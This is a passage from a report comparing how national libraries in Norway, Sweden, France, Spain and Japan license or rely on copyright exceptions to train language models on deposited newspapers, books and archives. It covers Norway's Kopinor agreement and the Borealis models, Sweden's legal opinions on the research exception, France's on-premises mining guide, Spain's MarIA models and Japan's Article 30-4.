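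An extended collective licence avoids the search. Under section 63 of the Norwegian Copyright Act, once the Norwegian Industrial Property Office has approved Kopinor as representative for this kind of use, the licence also covers published works by people outside Kopinor's member organisations. The library could then use the column for training on the same terms as everything else. If the columnist later asked for money, the library would refer her to Kopinor, which must deal with her claim. She could also withdraw her articles.

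It was uncertain whether the rules on extended licences cover AI training, so the library and Kopinor agreed that if the rules do not, each will pay half of any claims from third parties.

Publishers and authors can exclude their work before or after the agreement takes effect, but a later withdrawal applies only to future training. Rights holders can also list individual articles for removal, for example because of privacy or defamation, and the library must clear the listed articles from its corpus every three months. If so many withdrew that the remaining text was no longer representative, the library could ask to renegotiate or leave the agreement.

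A body that represents writers negotiated the terms of the Norwegian agreement, a public authority has to approve that body, and the library pays. The opt-out that the British government proposed had none of these features. The agreement is still open to the objection British writers made to an opt-out, because the columnist has almost certainly never heard of it. An extended licence falls short of asking each author, but nobody has found an affordable way to do that for the millions of old articles in a deposit library.

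### The Borealis models

The library released its first Borealis models on 26 May 2026, in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It adapted them from Gemma 3, a family of models that Google lets anyone download (National Library of Norway, 2026).

For this release, the library used the newspapers for only about 10,000 practice tasks, in which a model had to write a headline or an introductory paragraph. It published versions of the models trained with and without these tasks, which allows a cleaner comparison than any in Mímir. The versions trained with the newspaper tasks did slightly better on some measures. The library's developers found this encouraging but expected larger differences only after using the licensed text in pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from a large corpus.

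The developers reported that Borealis was strongest at Norwegian language, knowledge of Norway, following instructions and safety. NorMistral, another Norwegian model, was very strong on some translation and Sámi tasks, and Google's Gemma did better on several general measures. In most cases, safety training made Borealis slightly worse at other things.

The second generation came on 10 August, when two ministers attended the launch. Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser* reported that it was the first time anyone had used protected text from Norwegian newspapers in both pre-training and the later fine-tuning of language models in Bokmål and Nynorsk. (Mímir had done something close to this in 2024, but never released those models.)

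The library's AI laboratory describes an early test version, built on Google's newer Gemma 4, in NbAiLab's *borealis2-26b-a4b-preview*. The licensed newspapers supply 3.5 billion of the 35.9 billion words in its corpus, or about 10%, but 29% of the words in Nynorsk, the less common written form of Norwegian. The developers repeat the Nynorsk text ten times so that Bokmål, the more common form, does not dominate.

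By the laboratory's count, the newspapers contain only about 82,000 words in the Sámi languages, roughly the length of one novel, out of some 50 million in the corpus. The agreement's stated aim is to support models in Norwegian and Sámi, but the Sámi models will have to rely on other texts.

The preview's description gives detailed word counts but no test scores, so it does not show whether pre-training on the newspapers brought the larger gains the library hoped for. It also includes a warning that the model's safety training is unfinished. Mímir's results with Mistral are a reason to expect a modest effect on general tests. The newspapers could matter more for knowledge those tests barely measure, such as what happened in Norwegian politics last year.

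Sigma2, the national supercomputing provider that supplies the project, concedes in *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026) that Norwegian models cannot compete in size with the biggest international ones. It argues that a model refined for a well-defined field, such as health care, can outperform a far larger one in that field. That may be true of a hospital's own records and guidelines, but it is less obviously true of Norwegian in general, which the large companies' models also handle.

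### What users may do with the models

The newspapers' protection against competition from their own text depends on the licence that users accept when they download a model. The National Library of Norway's *NB-License* (2026) adapts Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence. Anyone in the world may use, change and sell the models without paying and without a time limit.

The licence adds two restrictions to protect the newspapers. Users must not deliberately try to extract the training text. They also must not run a service for the public whose main purpose is to summarise, copy or replace the licensed newspapers, unless they have a separate agreement with the copyright holders. Because of these restrictions, the models do not count as open source under the usual definition. Publishers in the agreement are exempt from the second restriction until they withdraw, which gives them a reason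 to stay.

A bank could therefore build a customer service assistant on Borealis, and a municipality could offer Borealis to schoolchildren for homework. But a start-up could not sell an app that gives readers a five-line summary of the day's news from Aftenposten, one of the largest papers. A general chatbot that occasionally summarises an article seems to be allowed, because replacing newspapers is not its main purpose. This leaves a sizeable gap in the restriction, since many readers already get their news summaries from general chatbots.

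Anyone who builds on the models must pass the restrictions on to their own users. The National Library of Norway's *FAQ on the model license* (2026) explains that the library would first warn someone who broke the rules, then end their licence if they did not stop. Under the agreement with Kopinor, the library must also look for breaches and help rights holders pursue them. The library would probably miss most breaches, since a company can run a downloaded model on its own computers without telling anyone.

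### Who gets the money

Half of the NOK 45 million goes to the newspapers' publishers and half to journalists. The journalists' half goes only to those who write, because the models learn only from text. The scheme sets aside sums for freelancers and for NTB, the national news agency, then gives each newspaper a share. The journalists there divide it equally, whether or not they belong to the union. Dag Idar Tryggestad, who leads the Norwegian Union of Journalists, told Journalisten that a typical payment would be NOK 2,000 to 4,000. Staff at small local papers may get more, up to about NOK 10,000, because fewer people share the money.

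This is a crude way to reward authors. The models learned from articles published up to 2024, but the payments seem to go largely to people who work at the papers now. A reporter who retired in 2020 after forty years may well get nothing, while a colleague hired last spring gets a full share. Tryggestad says that working out individual payments would require dedicated staff and use up millions of kroner from the fund. He is probably right about the cost. With only a few thousand kroner per person to share, calculating individual payments would use up much of the money.

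It is unclear whether NOK 45 million a year is the right price. Børset told Journalisten that it had been hard to find a clear level because no one had done this before, and that MBL would assess whether the payment was high enough. Divided by the 3.5 billion newspaper words in the Borealis 2 corpus, the payment is about NOK 0.013 per word per year, or NOK 6 for a 500-word article. At that rate, 80,000 words, the length of a typical book, cost about NOK 1,000 ($100) a year. Anthropic made a one-time payment of a few dollars for each used paperback it bought, and agreed to pay about $3,000 for each book it had pirated. The Norwegian price is between the two, so it seems neither absurd nor clearly fair.

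According to Digi.no's *Rekordutbetaling til norske forfattere og utgivere*, Kopinor distributed a record NOK 263 million in September 2026, about a sixth of it from the newspaper licence. The rest came from schools, universities and other organisations that pay to copy books and newspapers.

### Who gets the models

Norwegian taxpayers cover the whole cost, and companies then use the result for free. A consultancy in Oslo or a much larger firm in California can charge clients for a product built on Borealis without contributing to the newspapers' fee.

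The government intended this. The agreement's first clause describes an open foundation on which public bodies and private firms can build services, and roads and weather forecasts work the same way. Charging for the models would put off the schools and small firms the government most wants to reach. Bigger companies also gain less than it might appear, because the library gives away the models but not the corpus, so a developer that wants the newspaper text for its own model still has to pay the newspapers. The free models could slightly weaken the market for licences, since a firm that only needs decent Norwegian can now use Borealis, but such a firm was unlikely to have approached Aftenposten anyway.

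Another criticism is that Borealis 2 is built on a Google model. In the commentary *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles* ("Norway paid for the text, but the base model is Google's"), Nygård-Hansen (2026) calls Borealis 2 an important step towards Norwegian control of AI, but argues that the launch also shows how far Norway still is from real digital independence. If Google stopped releasing its models, the library would have to find another base or build its own.

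The agreement could also be criticised as inconsistent. Its preamble condemns an AI industry "largely based on unlawful use of copyrighted works", but clause 11 does not cover any training the library's base models have already had. The library pays for its 3.5 billion words of newspapers, then uses them to further train a model that Google had already trained on text for which these newspapers may never have been paid.

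Training from scratch would lower quality considerably. In Mímir, with the same protected works, the model that started from Mistral scored 483 and the one trained from scratch scored 442. A much larger computing budget might close the gap, but a model trained from scratch would probably be worse for years, and people would go on using foreign chatbots that pay Norwegian newspapers nothing. Starting from Gemma seems the better choice for now, though it somewhat weakens the claim that Norway has shown how to train AI lawfully, since payment is documented only for the Norwegian training material.

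### The unfunded agreement on books

Kopinor and the library have also finished negotiating an agreement on books, but it cannot take effect without money. When the government presented its 2027 budget on 7 October 2026, it funded the newspapers' second year and gave nothing for books. A week later the heads of Kopinor, the publishers' association and the association of non-fiction writers and translators published their open letter to Lubna Jaffery, the culture minister, under a title that means roughly "half done is not well done".

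They argue that a model needs both newspapers, which supply current language and public debate, and books, which add long connected texts, complex reasoning, specialist knowledge and literary style. They also point out that Jaffery had presented the previous year's budget as speeding up work on language models. The library currently has very little book text to work with. The Borealis 2 preview used about 370 million words of the library's scanned books, compared with the 18 billion words of protected books in Mímir.

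The evidence for books is weaker than the letter suggests. In Mímir, adding non-fiction to newspapers barely raised the total, from 440.4 to 441.0, and adding all books lowered it to 435.6. The letter's best argument is that a model learns to handle long documents by training on them, which Mímir could not test. A ministry with a tight budget might reasonably ask for that experiment before paying, and it would be fairly cheap because the library already has the files.

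Price may be the larger obstacle. If books cost as much per word as newspapers, 18 billion words would cost about NOK 230 million a year, five times the newspaper fee. The negotiators would surely have agreed on a lower rate for old and out-of-print books, but even a third of that would be more than the state now pays for newspapers. The government could start with, for example, non-fiction from before 2000, which would be cheaper and fill a gap the newspapers leave.

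A change in the law could also affect the agreement. Norway is outside the EU but follows many of its rules, and it had not yet adopted the EU's research exception for data mining when the library and Kopinor signed. On 27 March 2026 the government submitted a copyright bill, Prop. 41 LS, to parliament. If Norwegian law gained such an exception, the library could argue that it no longer needed to pay for training done purely as research, and either side could ask to renegotiate the fee on the grounds that a basic assumption had changed. But the exception would be a poor replacement for the licence, because the library gives Borealis to companies for commercial use, which is difficult to describe as research.

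## Sweden and France: training under the research exception

The National Library of Sweden trains AI models on its collections, including deposited newspapers, without asking or paying the rights holders. It relies on an EU copyright exception for research, which Norway had not adopted when its library agreed to pay for newspapers. The French national library relies on the same exception but concludes that it can mine deposited works only inside its own buildings.

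### The two exceptions in EU law

The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, Articles 3 and 4, which member states had to write into their own laws. The directive defines mining broadly, as any automated analysis of digital text and data that aims to extract information such as patterns, trends and correlations (quoted in Maurel 2025, *TDM et IA*, a presentation for French researchers).

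| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, including libraries open to the public | Anyone |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any purpose, including commercial |
| Lawful access | Required | Required |
| Can owners refuse? | No, and a contract cannot take the right away | Yes, by an express opt-out |

In Britain, anybody doing non-commercial research can use section 29A. Article 3 covers only certain kinds of institution, but it gives them more room to work with companies. The directive's recitals, which explain its aims, allow for partnerships between public bodies and private firms. A company cannot use Article 3 itself. Under Article 4 it could scan a 1985 novel it had bought, unless the rights holder had opted out, but it would have no right to a library's scan of the book.

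Lawyers still disagree about whether training a chatbot counts as mining. The directive predates ChatGPT by three years, and its definition covers extracting information, while a chatbot also learns phrasing and style. But a recital in the EU's 2024 AI Act refers to the mining exceptions when it discusses training, which suggests that EU legislators thought the exceptions covered it.

### Sweden's small digital collection

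The Swedish library has a legal basis for mining far more than it has digitised, but this is of little use for deposited books that exist only on paper. According to Kungliga biblioteket's *Analys och förberedelse för en bredare användning av Kungl. bibliotekets språkmodeller*, the library's 2026 final report to the government, only 3 to 4% of its collection is digital, far less than in Norway. The share is about a quarter for daily newspapers and some 80% for audiovisual material, and the library's training text apparently comes from the newspapers.

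Swedish deposit law is a further obstacle. A 2012 Act covers electronic deposit, but a 1993 Act on physical documents takes precedence. When a publisher issues a novel both on paper and as an e-book, the library receives the paper copy and cannot demand the e-book, the audiobook or the file that went to the printer. It even has to scan current newspapers, which existed as digital files before they were printed. British libraries, by contrast, hold plenty of deposited files but are allowed to make little use of them.

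In 2021 an official inquiry (SOU 2021:32) proposed letting the library collect the digital originals of printed works, so that staff would no longer need to scan new books and newspapers and could concentrate on older ones. Five years later, government officials were still working on the proposal. According to the library, Britain, France, Spain, Germany, Norway and Estonia have already moved in this direction. CENL described adapting print-era deposit laws as a concern for national libraries generally.

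The reform would not digitise the books already on the shelves. Another inquiry suggested in 2021 that the library and two other heritage bodies should share SEK 800 million over three years for digitisation, but Sweden has never had a large national programme. The library now estimates that expanding its digitisation would cost a further SEK 10 million a year, or about $1 million, including structuring and checking the data. At the $16 a book estimated for Google's programme, that would pay for a little over 60,000 books a year.

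### How parliamentary debates became a speech model

KB-Whisper, a Swedish adaptation of OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper, is the library's best example of an archive becoming training data. (KB is short for the library's Swedish name.) The team trained it on more than 50,000 hours of Swedish recordings paired with text from subtitles, parliamentary records and word-for-word transcripts made in earlier research. The largest version makes half as many word errors in Swedish as the comparable international model. Some smaller versions, with a tenth of the parameters or fewer, do at least as well as the best large international models and run on an ordinary laptop. A hospital or a newspaper could therefore transcribe a confidential interview without sending the recording to a foreign company.

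About 40% of the training data came from debates in the Swedish parliament. Parliament kept its recordings and written records, and archivists digitised the older ones. Parliament then published them as open data, partly with the library's help, and a research project called SWERIK structured and annotated the records of debates back to 1867. The library's engineers needed all of this work to match the speech to the text on that scale.

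KB-Whisper shows that a well-kept archive can make a measurable difference to a model, much larger than the difference protected books and newspapers made to the Mistral-based models in Norway's Mímir experiment. It is weaker evidence for training on deposited books. Parliament publishes its debates openly, so 40% of the data depended neither on legal deposit nor, probably, on the research exception. A transcription tool also does not compete with the people whose speech it was trained on, whereas a model that writes articles might compete with journalists.

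Deposit law limits the training data for the next version of KB-Whisper because the library cannot require broadcasters to hand over subtitles with their programmes. The library estimates that it holds hundreds of thousands of hours of sound and video without matching text, and probably more than a million. A million hours would be 20 times the KB-Whisper training set.

### The two legal opinions

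The library has made about 80 models and releases them openly. Statistics Sweden uses one of them, KB-BERT, to help analyse written survey answers. Organisations representing Swedish textbook authors, newspaper publishers and others have objected that the law is unsettled, and several have sent the library formal opt-outs. The library considers the opt-outs ineffective because they apply only to Sweden's version of Article 4, while it relies entirely on section 15b of the Copyright Act, which implements Article 3. Section 15b does not entitle rights holders to payment.

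To support this position, Kungliga biblioteket commissioned opinions from the law firm Delphi and from Jan Rosén, an emeritus professor at Stockholm University who co-wrote a commentary on Swedish copyright law. The library printed both opinions in full. Delphi and Rosén agree that its existing work falls under section 15b.

Delphi divides the section into three conditions. The library must be one of the listed institutions, and it easily qualifies because it is open to the public and also looks after film and sound recordings. The copying must also serve research. The Swedish text refers only to "research purposes", but the English, French and German versions of the directive refer to "scientific research", so Delphi applies the stricter wording. It borrows tests from the OECD and Europe's data protection authorities, under which research should be systematic, independent, open to checking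 and aimed at new knowledge. Delphi finds that the library meets these tests because a researcher with a doctorate leads each project, no company controls the work or sees the results early, and the library publishes the models.

The third condition is lawful access. Delphi was instructed to assume this, so the firm did not analyse it closely. It added only that deposit law gives the library a clear right to hold the works. That right does not by itself permit copying. Rosén is more careful. He accepts that a library can gain lawful access through a statutory exception, but adds that any conditions the exception places on using the work still apply. He does not examine what conditions Swedish deposit law or its related exceptions might impose.

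Delphi could have made a good argument for the library. Article 3 names libraries as beneficiaries, and it would do little for them if they could not mine the books on their own shelves. A publisher could answer that access normally involves a sale or subscription, so the publisher has at least been paid once, whereas the law requires publishers to give deposit libraries free copies. The text of Article 3 does not require payment, which favours the library.

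The opinions also differ over generative models, which write new text. Delphi says that the type of model is not decisive as long as the purpose is scientific. Rosén agrees in principle, but thinks that developing a generative model would in practice require the rights holders' permission, even if only the library's own staff used it, because the model might reproduce the works it was trained on. In its summary for ministers, the library reported that the exception does not depend on the type of model and that a model unable to reproduce protected works needs no further permission, but it left out Rosén's conclusion about generative models.

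Both opinions rely on the library's own statement that its models contain no protected text and cannot reproduce their training data. That is plausible for tools that classify documents, correct OCR errors or pick out names. Delphi noted that the current models are useful for description and prediction but not for advanced text generation. The library has also discussed future models that would follow instructions to summarise, explain or modernise texts. Those would be closer to chatbots, and the opinions would support them less well.

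The library also framed the questions, the first of which was whether the lawyers read section 15b differently from the library. Neither lawyer had to argue the authors' side, and the library knew of no Swedish court that had ruled on the section. The opinions are competent advice to a client, and a judge who heard both sides might still agree with them.

### Is work for a government agency research?

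The library proposes to supply language models to other public agencies through commissioned research, in which a client orders and often pays for the work. Some models would go to an "AI workshop" that the Social Insurance Agency and the Tax Agency are setting up for the public sector. The library would provide models and advice, and each agency would run its own services.

Delphi and Rosén both accept that section 15b can cover such work. Delphi argues that the law separates the search for knowledge from activity aimed directly at commercial exploitation, rather than pure from applied research. The directive's recitals allow even partnerships with private firms. A commission can therefore qualify if the researchers keep their independence and the client gets no exclusive right to the results. Rosén adds that the library must keep full scientific control and that nobody who funds the work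 may see the results before others. In his view, the research must also either be non-profit, reinvest all profits in research or serve a state-recognised public interest.

This argument is convincing on commercial influence, since the Tax Agency is not a company and the library would publish the model. But it does not show that the work is scientific. Rosén himself notes that Swedish lawmakers excluded a general search for information, even when professional researchers carry it out.

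The Tax Agency has told the library that it has trouble finding relevant documents across its old computer systems. Suppose it wants a model to find them. The library would be doing research if it tested whether training on historical newspapers improves searches of official Swedish, and published the method and results. A routine update a year later to add the latest tax rules would be software maintenance for a client, because under the OECD test that Delphi cites, research must be novel and its outcome uncertain.

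The conditions in the library's question to the lawyers would not reliably separate the two cases. The library asked them to assume that a researcher with a doctorate led the project and that it had a research question. An agency could meet both conditions on paper for almost any software project. A better test is whether the library would still have a reason to do the project if nobody learned anything new from it. If so, it should probably get permission for the protected works.

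Sweden's Productivity Commission estimated that the library would need an extra SEK 50 to 100 million a year to serve the wider public sector. The library expects much of the cost to come from continuous updating, security checks and support, which look more like running a service than like research.

### The French guide: mining on the premises

In April 2026 the French national library (BnF) and INA, the institute that keeps France's broadcasting archive, published a legal guide to using heritage collections for generative AI. They wrote it for ArGiMi, a state-funded consortium of public bodies and private companies that develops large French-language models. *Guide juridique sur l'utilisation des données patrimoniales* (Codant, Musitelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as of 2025 and derives a right to mine deposited works from two separate exceptions.

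Under French heritage law, rights holders cannot stop accredited researchers from consulting deposited works on the premises, at individual workstations reserved for them. The law also allows the copying needed for that consultation. The BnF digitises some deposited documents on this basis and shows researchers the files in its reading rooms, but nobody may save them to a memory stick or email them. Consulting a protected work elsewhere requires written permission from every rights holder.

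Codant and colleagues argue that this right of consultation provides the lawful access that Article 3 requires. No French statute says that the two exceptions can be combined. The guide relies on a 2014 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a reader's copy of a work digitised for library terminals could be lawful under a separate exception for private copying or photocopying. The comparison is reasonable but not exact, because EU law requires compensation for rights holders under the private copying and photocopying exceptions, while the research mining exception gives them none.

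An institution that combines exceptions must also meet the conditions of both. Because deposit law allows consultation only on site, Codant and colleagues conclude that the institution must use and store the data on its premises. The BnF could mine a deposited 1985 novel in Paris for research, but could not send the scan to a university in Lyon or an AI company's data centre.

The Swedish library cites this passage as agreeing with its own experts, but its Swedish translation changes the meaning. The French text limits use to "les emprises" of the institution, meaning its physical premises, while the Swedish version limits use to the organisation. An organisation can use a supercomputer in another city and still keep control of its data, and the Swedish library says that researchers can sometimes make copies for training on EuroHPC, Europe's shared supercomputers. Under the French reading,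 doing this with protected deposit copies would be unlawful unless the rights holders agreed. Sweden has its own deposit law, so the French limit does not automatically apply there. But the limit follows from the principle Rosén stated, that the conditions of an exception continue to apply, and the Swedish library has not explained why its position is different.

Training on the premises is possible but slow. A library with 64 AI chips would need almost six months to repeat the training for Norway's Mímir experiment, which produced only small models. French law lets a library ask others to make the copies on its behalf, including under a non-profit partnership with a private firm, so a company's engineers might work on the library's machines. The library would still have to buy and cool those machines, and it could not train a model on the scale of ChatGPT.

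Newspapers and broadcasts also contain personal information about living people, which data protection law covers whether or not copyright has expired. According to Codant and colleagues, the institution's public-interest mission may serve as the legal basis for processing that information in a research model. A company that develops the model further for its own business would presumably need a different basis. *Synthèse du guide juridique sur l'utilisation des données patrimoniales* (Codant, Musitelli and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the guide, gives the example of a photograph whose use may require permission from both the photographer and the person in the picture.

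### Permission for companies, exceptions for libraries

The French guide is much less favourable to commercial developers. Codant and colleagues think that Article 4's opt-out openly conflicts with the Berne Convention's ban on formalities and is hard to enforce. They also apply the "three-step test", under which an exception must cover only special cases, not interfere with the normal exploitation of a work and not unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. They doubt that large-scale training passes the last two parts when the model's output could replace the works it was trained on. They conclude that companies should get permission before training on works in copyright.

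To support its claim that opt-outs do not work in practice, the guide cites a 2025 report to France's advisory council on literary and artistic property about how to pay for cultural content used by AI. BnF was consulted for the report, which identified BnF and INA as important sources of training data. Both institutions therefore have an interest in the outcome. INA already sells licences to programmes in its archive, and BnF depends on publishers to deposit their books. An interpretation that lets libraries do research while companies pay suits them both, although it is also a natural reading of the directive.

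A Danish expert group reached a similar position in its report of 15 September 2025. The culture ministry had appointed the group, which included a member from the Royal Danish Library. According to the Swedish library, the group wanted to keep the special exceptions for research and made ten recommendations aimed at commercial AI, including more openness about training data, ways to give or refuse consent, and collective licences. The Swedish library counts this as support for its own approach. The Danish group supports mining by researchers, but that does not settle whether a model made for a tax office counts as research.

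The same problem affects the Swedish library's use of a European Parliament report from February 2026. The report is not binding and mostly calls for stronger rights for creators. One paragraph calls on the European Commission to protect non-commercial innovation, as well as research and education, especially in research organisations and heritage institutions. This is encouraging for libraries that do research, but offers little reassurance to a library whose models end up in commercial products.

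### When companies use a research model

Suppose the Swedish library trains a model on deposited newspapers to study how the language has changed, then publishes the weights. A bank uses them to build a customer service assistant. Each step seems acceptable by itself, but the bank profits from newspapers whose publishers may have refused to let companies train on them.

The library's defenders can point out that Article 3 concerns why the institution made the copies. The library copied the newspapers for research, and the bank has not copied them. A university does not lose its research status when a battery maker reads its published papers. The directive is mainly meant to prevent privileged access for a company that controls the research. Publishing the model for everyone is the most direct way to avoid this, and Delphi counts open publication in the library's favour. The bank also does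 not need the newspapers' permission to use the weights if they contain no protected text.

Publishers reply that this makes their right to refuse under Article 4 nearly useless, because a company that could not lawfully train on a newspaper could wait for a library to do it. The directive's rules on influence would apply to a company that controlled the project, but not to one that downloaded the resulting model.

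The Swedish library's stated aims help the publishers here. The library argues that institutions should share open-weight models because copyright and security make the training data hard to share. It describes those models as common infrastructure on which companies and universities can compete. Sharing them is a sensible way to avoid training the same model several times, but it also makes commercial use one of the intended results, so a judge could reasonably ask whether research was the real purpose of the copying.

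The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a research model can lose its special status under that law when it is released. The copyright directive has no equivalent rule. According to Codant and colleagues, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting opt-outs, but the opt-outs do not apply to data mining for scientific research by cultural institutions. A newspaper might therefore learn from the summary that a library had trained a model on its articles and still have no right to object.

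German courts have considered a similar situation. LAION, a German non-profit, downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke while building a free dataset of links to images with text descriptions. Companies used the dataset to train commercial image generators. In September 2024 the Hamburg regional court held that Germany's version of Article 3 covered the download. It reasoned that building a dataset can be a step towards research and that LAION had published its dataset for free. It did not think the companies' use changed this. An appeal court in Hamburg upheld the result in December 2025.

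Those rulings help the Swedish library, but LAION had an easier case to defend. LAION published links and descriptions, while the library publishes trained models. The photograph was already on the open web, whereas publishers must by law send their newspapers to the library. Models that memorise their training text carry a further legal risk, because the Munich court held in GEMA v OpenAI that the German text and data mining exception did not cover the copies of song lyrics in the model. A library that released a model containing such copies would be distributing the works as well as its research.

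The EU's Court of Justice can settle how the directive applies in every member state. By the time the French guide appeared, a Budapest court had asked the Court of Justice about AI training in a case between a publisher, Like Company, and Google. Codant and colleagues expected the case to be the Court of Justice's first opportunity to decide whether the mining exceptions cover training.

On the present evidence, genuine research should still count as research if others later use the model commercially. Otherwise libraries could publish hardly any models, because they cannot control who downloads them. The exception is a much weaker basis for a general chatbot that a library builds mainly for agencies and companies. For such a model, the library could buy a licence, as Norway did, or leave out the works of anyone who has opted out. Sweden would then lose some of its best modern newspaper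 text, but publishers could no longer complain that the library had helped companies get around their refusal.

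## Spain and Japan: deposited collections supplied to public research teams

The national libraries of Spain and Japan have supplied material to public research centres that had the computers and engineers to train models, whereas the Swedish library trains its own. Spain's library provided the text of its web archive without any published legal basis. Japanese law would let the national library supply almost everything, but the library has so far offered only government publications and a list of web addresses.

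### A decade of Spanish websites

Once a year the National Library of Spain crawls every website whose address ends in .es, using software that visits the pages and saves copies. It also makes smaller collections of sites on particular subjects and events, and of sites that may soon disappear. *MarIA* (Gutiérrez-Fandiño, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained four language models using only the crawls from 2009 to 2019, without adding other sources such as Wikipedia.

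The library first extracted the paragraphs, headings and link texts from the stored web pages on its own premises, which produced 59 terabytes of files. The Barcelona team then removed documents that were very short or full of program code, repaired garbled characters and deleted sentences that did not seem to be Spanish. This cleaning took 100 computers four days and left 2 terabytes. Removing duplicates cut that to 570 gigabytes, about 1% of the original size.

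The 59 terabytes included descriptive data as well as text, so less text was lost than it seems. Over 70% of the cleaned text duplicated other text in the corpus, probably because an annual crawl saves an unchanged page again every year.

Gutiérrez-Fandiño and colleagues give the corpus's final size as both 135 billion words and 135 billion tokens. Tokens must be right, because the corpus's 570 gigabytes allow only about four characters for each, and an average Spanish word with its space takes about six. That suggests roughly 95 billion words, which was still huge for the time. *RigoBERTa* (2022), a paper on a rival model, puts the training text for BETO, the first public Spanish-only model, at about 18 gigabytes.

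### How good the MarIA models were

Two of the four models are built on a design called RoBERTa. They learn by filling in missing words, and developers adapt them to tasks such as sorting documents. The other two, built on GPT-2, write text. The team found no suitable Spanish tests for the writing models, so it compared only the RoBERTa models with earlier models. The table gives scores out of 100 on the nine tasks.

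| Task | MarIA base | MarIA large | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news by topic | 96.6 | 97.0 | 97.1 |
| Finding names, first dataset | 88.5 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| Finding names, second dataset | 89.6 | 90.5 | 88.6 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 90.2 | 91.5 | 90.5 |
| Labelling parts of speech, first dataset | 99.1 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Labelling parts of speech, second dataset | 98.5 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
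| Answering questions about a passage | 79.2 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| Judging how similar two sentences are | 85.3 | 84.1 | 81.6 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 80.2 | 82.6 | 81.3 |

One of the two MarIA models scored highest on eight of the nine tasks, but the large model had 355 million parameters, about three times as many as its main rivals. The base model was about the same size as those rivals, and on unrounded scores it beat them on four tasks, tied on one and lost on four. In question answering it only matched BETO, despite being trained on about 30 times as much text. The widest gap, in judging similarity, comes from a test set of only 156 items.

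The archive looks more useful when MarIA's base model is compared with BERTIN, a model of the same design and size trained on an ordinary public web crawl. MarIA scored higher on seven tasks, with a lead of 2.5 points in question answering. BERTIN's developers used only a sample of their crawl to save computing time, so the library's text may not account for the whole difference.

Gutiérrez-Fandiño and colleagues' models had their widest lead on three tests that the team says were not based on Wikipedia. The team suggests this is because the rival models had trained on Wikipedia, and so on the material in the other tests. That explanation does not work for one of the three, a set of 18,817 questions that the team commissioned, because some of the questions were written from Spanish Wikipedia articles.

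### On what terms Spain's library supplied the text

Gutiérrez-Fandiño and colleagues do not give a legal basis for the transfer. They released the models to everyone, and *A Survey of Spanish Clinical Language Models* (2023) lists the large RoBERTa model under the Apache 2.0 licence. But they held back the corpus until the library "determines the legal aspects of it".

The EU's research exception is an unlikely legal basis for the supply, because Spain did not write it into national law until November 2021, months after the paper first appeared. Deposit law is not an obvious basis either. Spain extended deposit to websites in 2011, two years after the library began crawling them, and a right to collect a page does not normally include a right to pass it on. The 2003 Act would have stopped a British deposit library from passing on pages in this way.

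MarIA is now mainly of historical interest. Its biggest model had 774 million parameters, about a ninth as many as the Norwegian Mímir models of 2024. The Barcelona centre has since led ALIA, a much larger family of public models for Spanish and Spain's other official languages, such as Catalan and Basque. MarIA's terms are a poor guide to ALIA's. Now that the research exception is in force, the library would have a clearer basis for supplying text to ALIA than it had for MarIA. However, public models that companies can build on would raise the same question about research that the Swedish library faces.

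### Deposit with compensation in Japan

Japan, unlike Britain, pays publishers for legal deposit and can fine those that fail to comply. Under the National Diet Library Law, a private publisher must send one copy of each new publication to the National Diet Library, which serves Japan's parliament, within 30 days. The library pays compensation, normally half the retail price plus postage. A publisher that fails to deposit without good reason can be fined up to five times the retail price. For a ¥2,000 book, the compensation would normally be ¥1,000 plus postage, and the maximum fine would be ¥10,000.

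Compensation largely addresses the old complaint that deposit is confiscation, but it covers only the printed copy, not the copyright. Government bodies must also deposit their publications, without compensation.

### From scans to searchable text

Japanese copyright law lets the National Diet Library digitise a book so that readers can use the scan and spare the original. Unlike a British library, it does not first have to check whether it could buy another copy. After scanning a book, the library stores the paper copy and normally stops issuing it to readers. In June 2025 it offered 4.7 million digitised items, including 2.5 million books, according to *資料デジタル化及び利用に係る関係者協議会（令和7年度第1回）* (2025), its papers for a meeting with rights holders.

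Digitisation in Japan costs more per book than Google's programme did. A supplementary budget set aside ¥2.81 billion to digitise about 250,000 more books, or about ¥11,000 each. At 150 yen to the dollar, that is about $75, compared with an estimated $16 for Google. The Japanese figure includes temporary staff, and many of the items are awkward to digitise, such as official pamphlets.

In 2009 the National Diet Library and the rights holders agreed that preservation scanning would produce only images for the time being, and left text conversion to later talks. The library's progress report (2025) shows that about 50,000 items had machine-readable text in March 2021. A year later 2.47 million did. The library then built its own OCR program for its scans and has been running it since January 2024. By June 2025 readers could search the full text of 3.35 million items, about 70% of the digitised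 collection.

Anyone may download the text of about 280,000 of the books and 80,000 pre-modern works, because their copyright has expired. Text still in copyright can be searched, and people with visual impairments can have it read aloud, but the library does not publish it.

### What Article 30-4 permits

Article 30-4 of the Japanese Copyright Act, in force since 2019, lets anyone use a work in any way necessary if the purpose is not for a person to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses. The article lists information analysis as an example. It covers both commercial and non-commercial use and gives rights holders no opt-out. It also covers more than copying, so it can allow a user to give the text to somebody else, which the British mining exception does not.

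The article does not apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests. The usual example is a developer copying a database that its owner sells for analysis. As Japanese publishers start to sell their books as training data, more of them could claim that copying harms their interests in the same way.

On its face, Article 30-4 would let the library scan a 1985 novel by a living author and give the text to an AI company. The library similarly concluded that the OCR text from its own collection could lawfully be used to train generative AI.

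### What the library has supplied

The library had already supplied text to researchers on a small scale in the 2022 financial year, under individual written agreements that limited its use to purposes copyright law allows, such as machine learning. Those projects have ended, and all the data had been deleted by July 2024.

The next month the National Institute of Informatics (NII), a public research institute in Tokyo, asked for the OCR text to train Japanese language models. NII runs LLM-jp, an open project with over 2,600 participants from universities and companies. The library asked the researchers how they would handle the data and took a year to decide.

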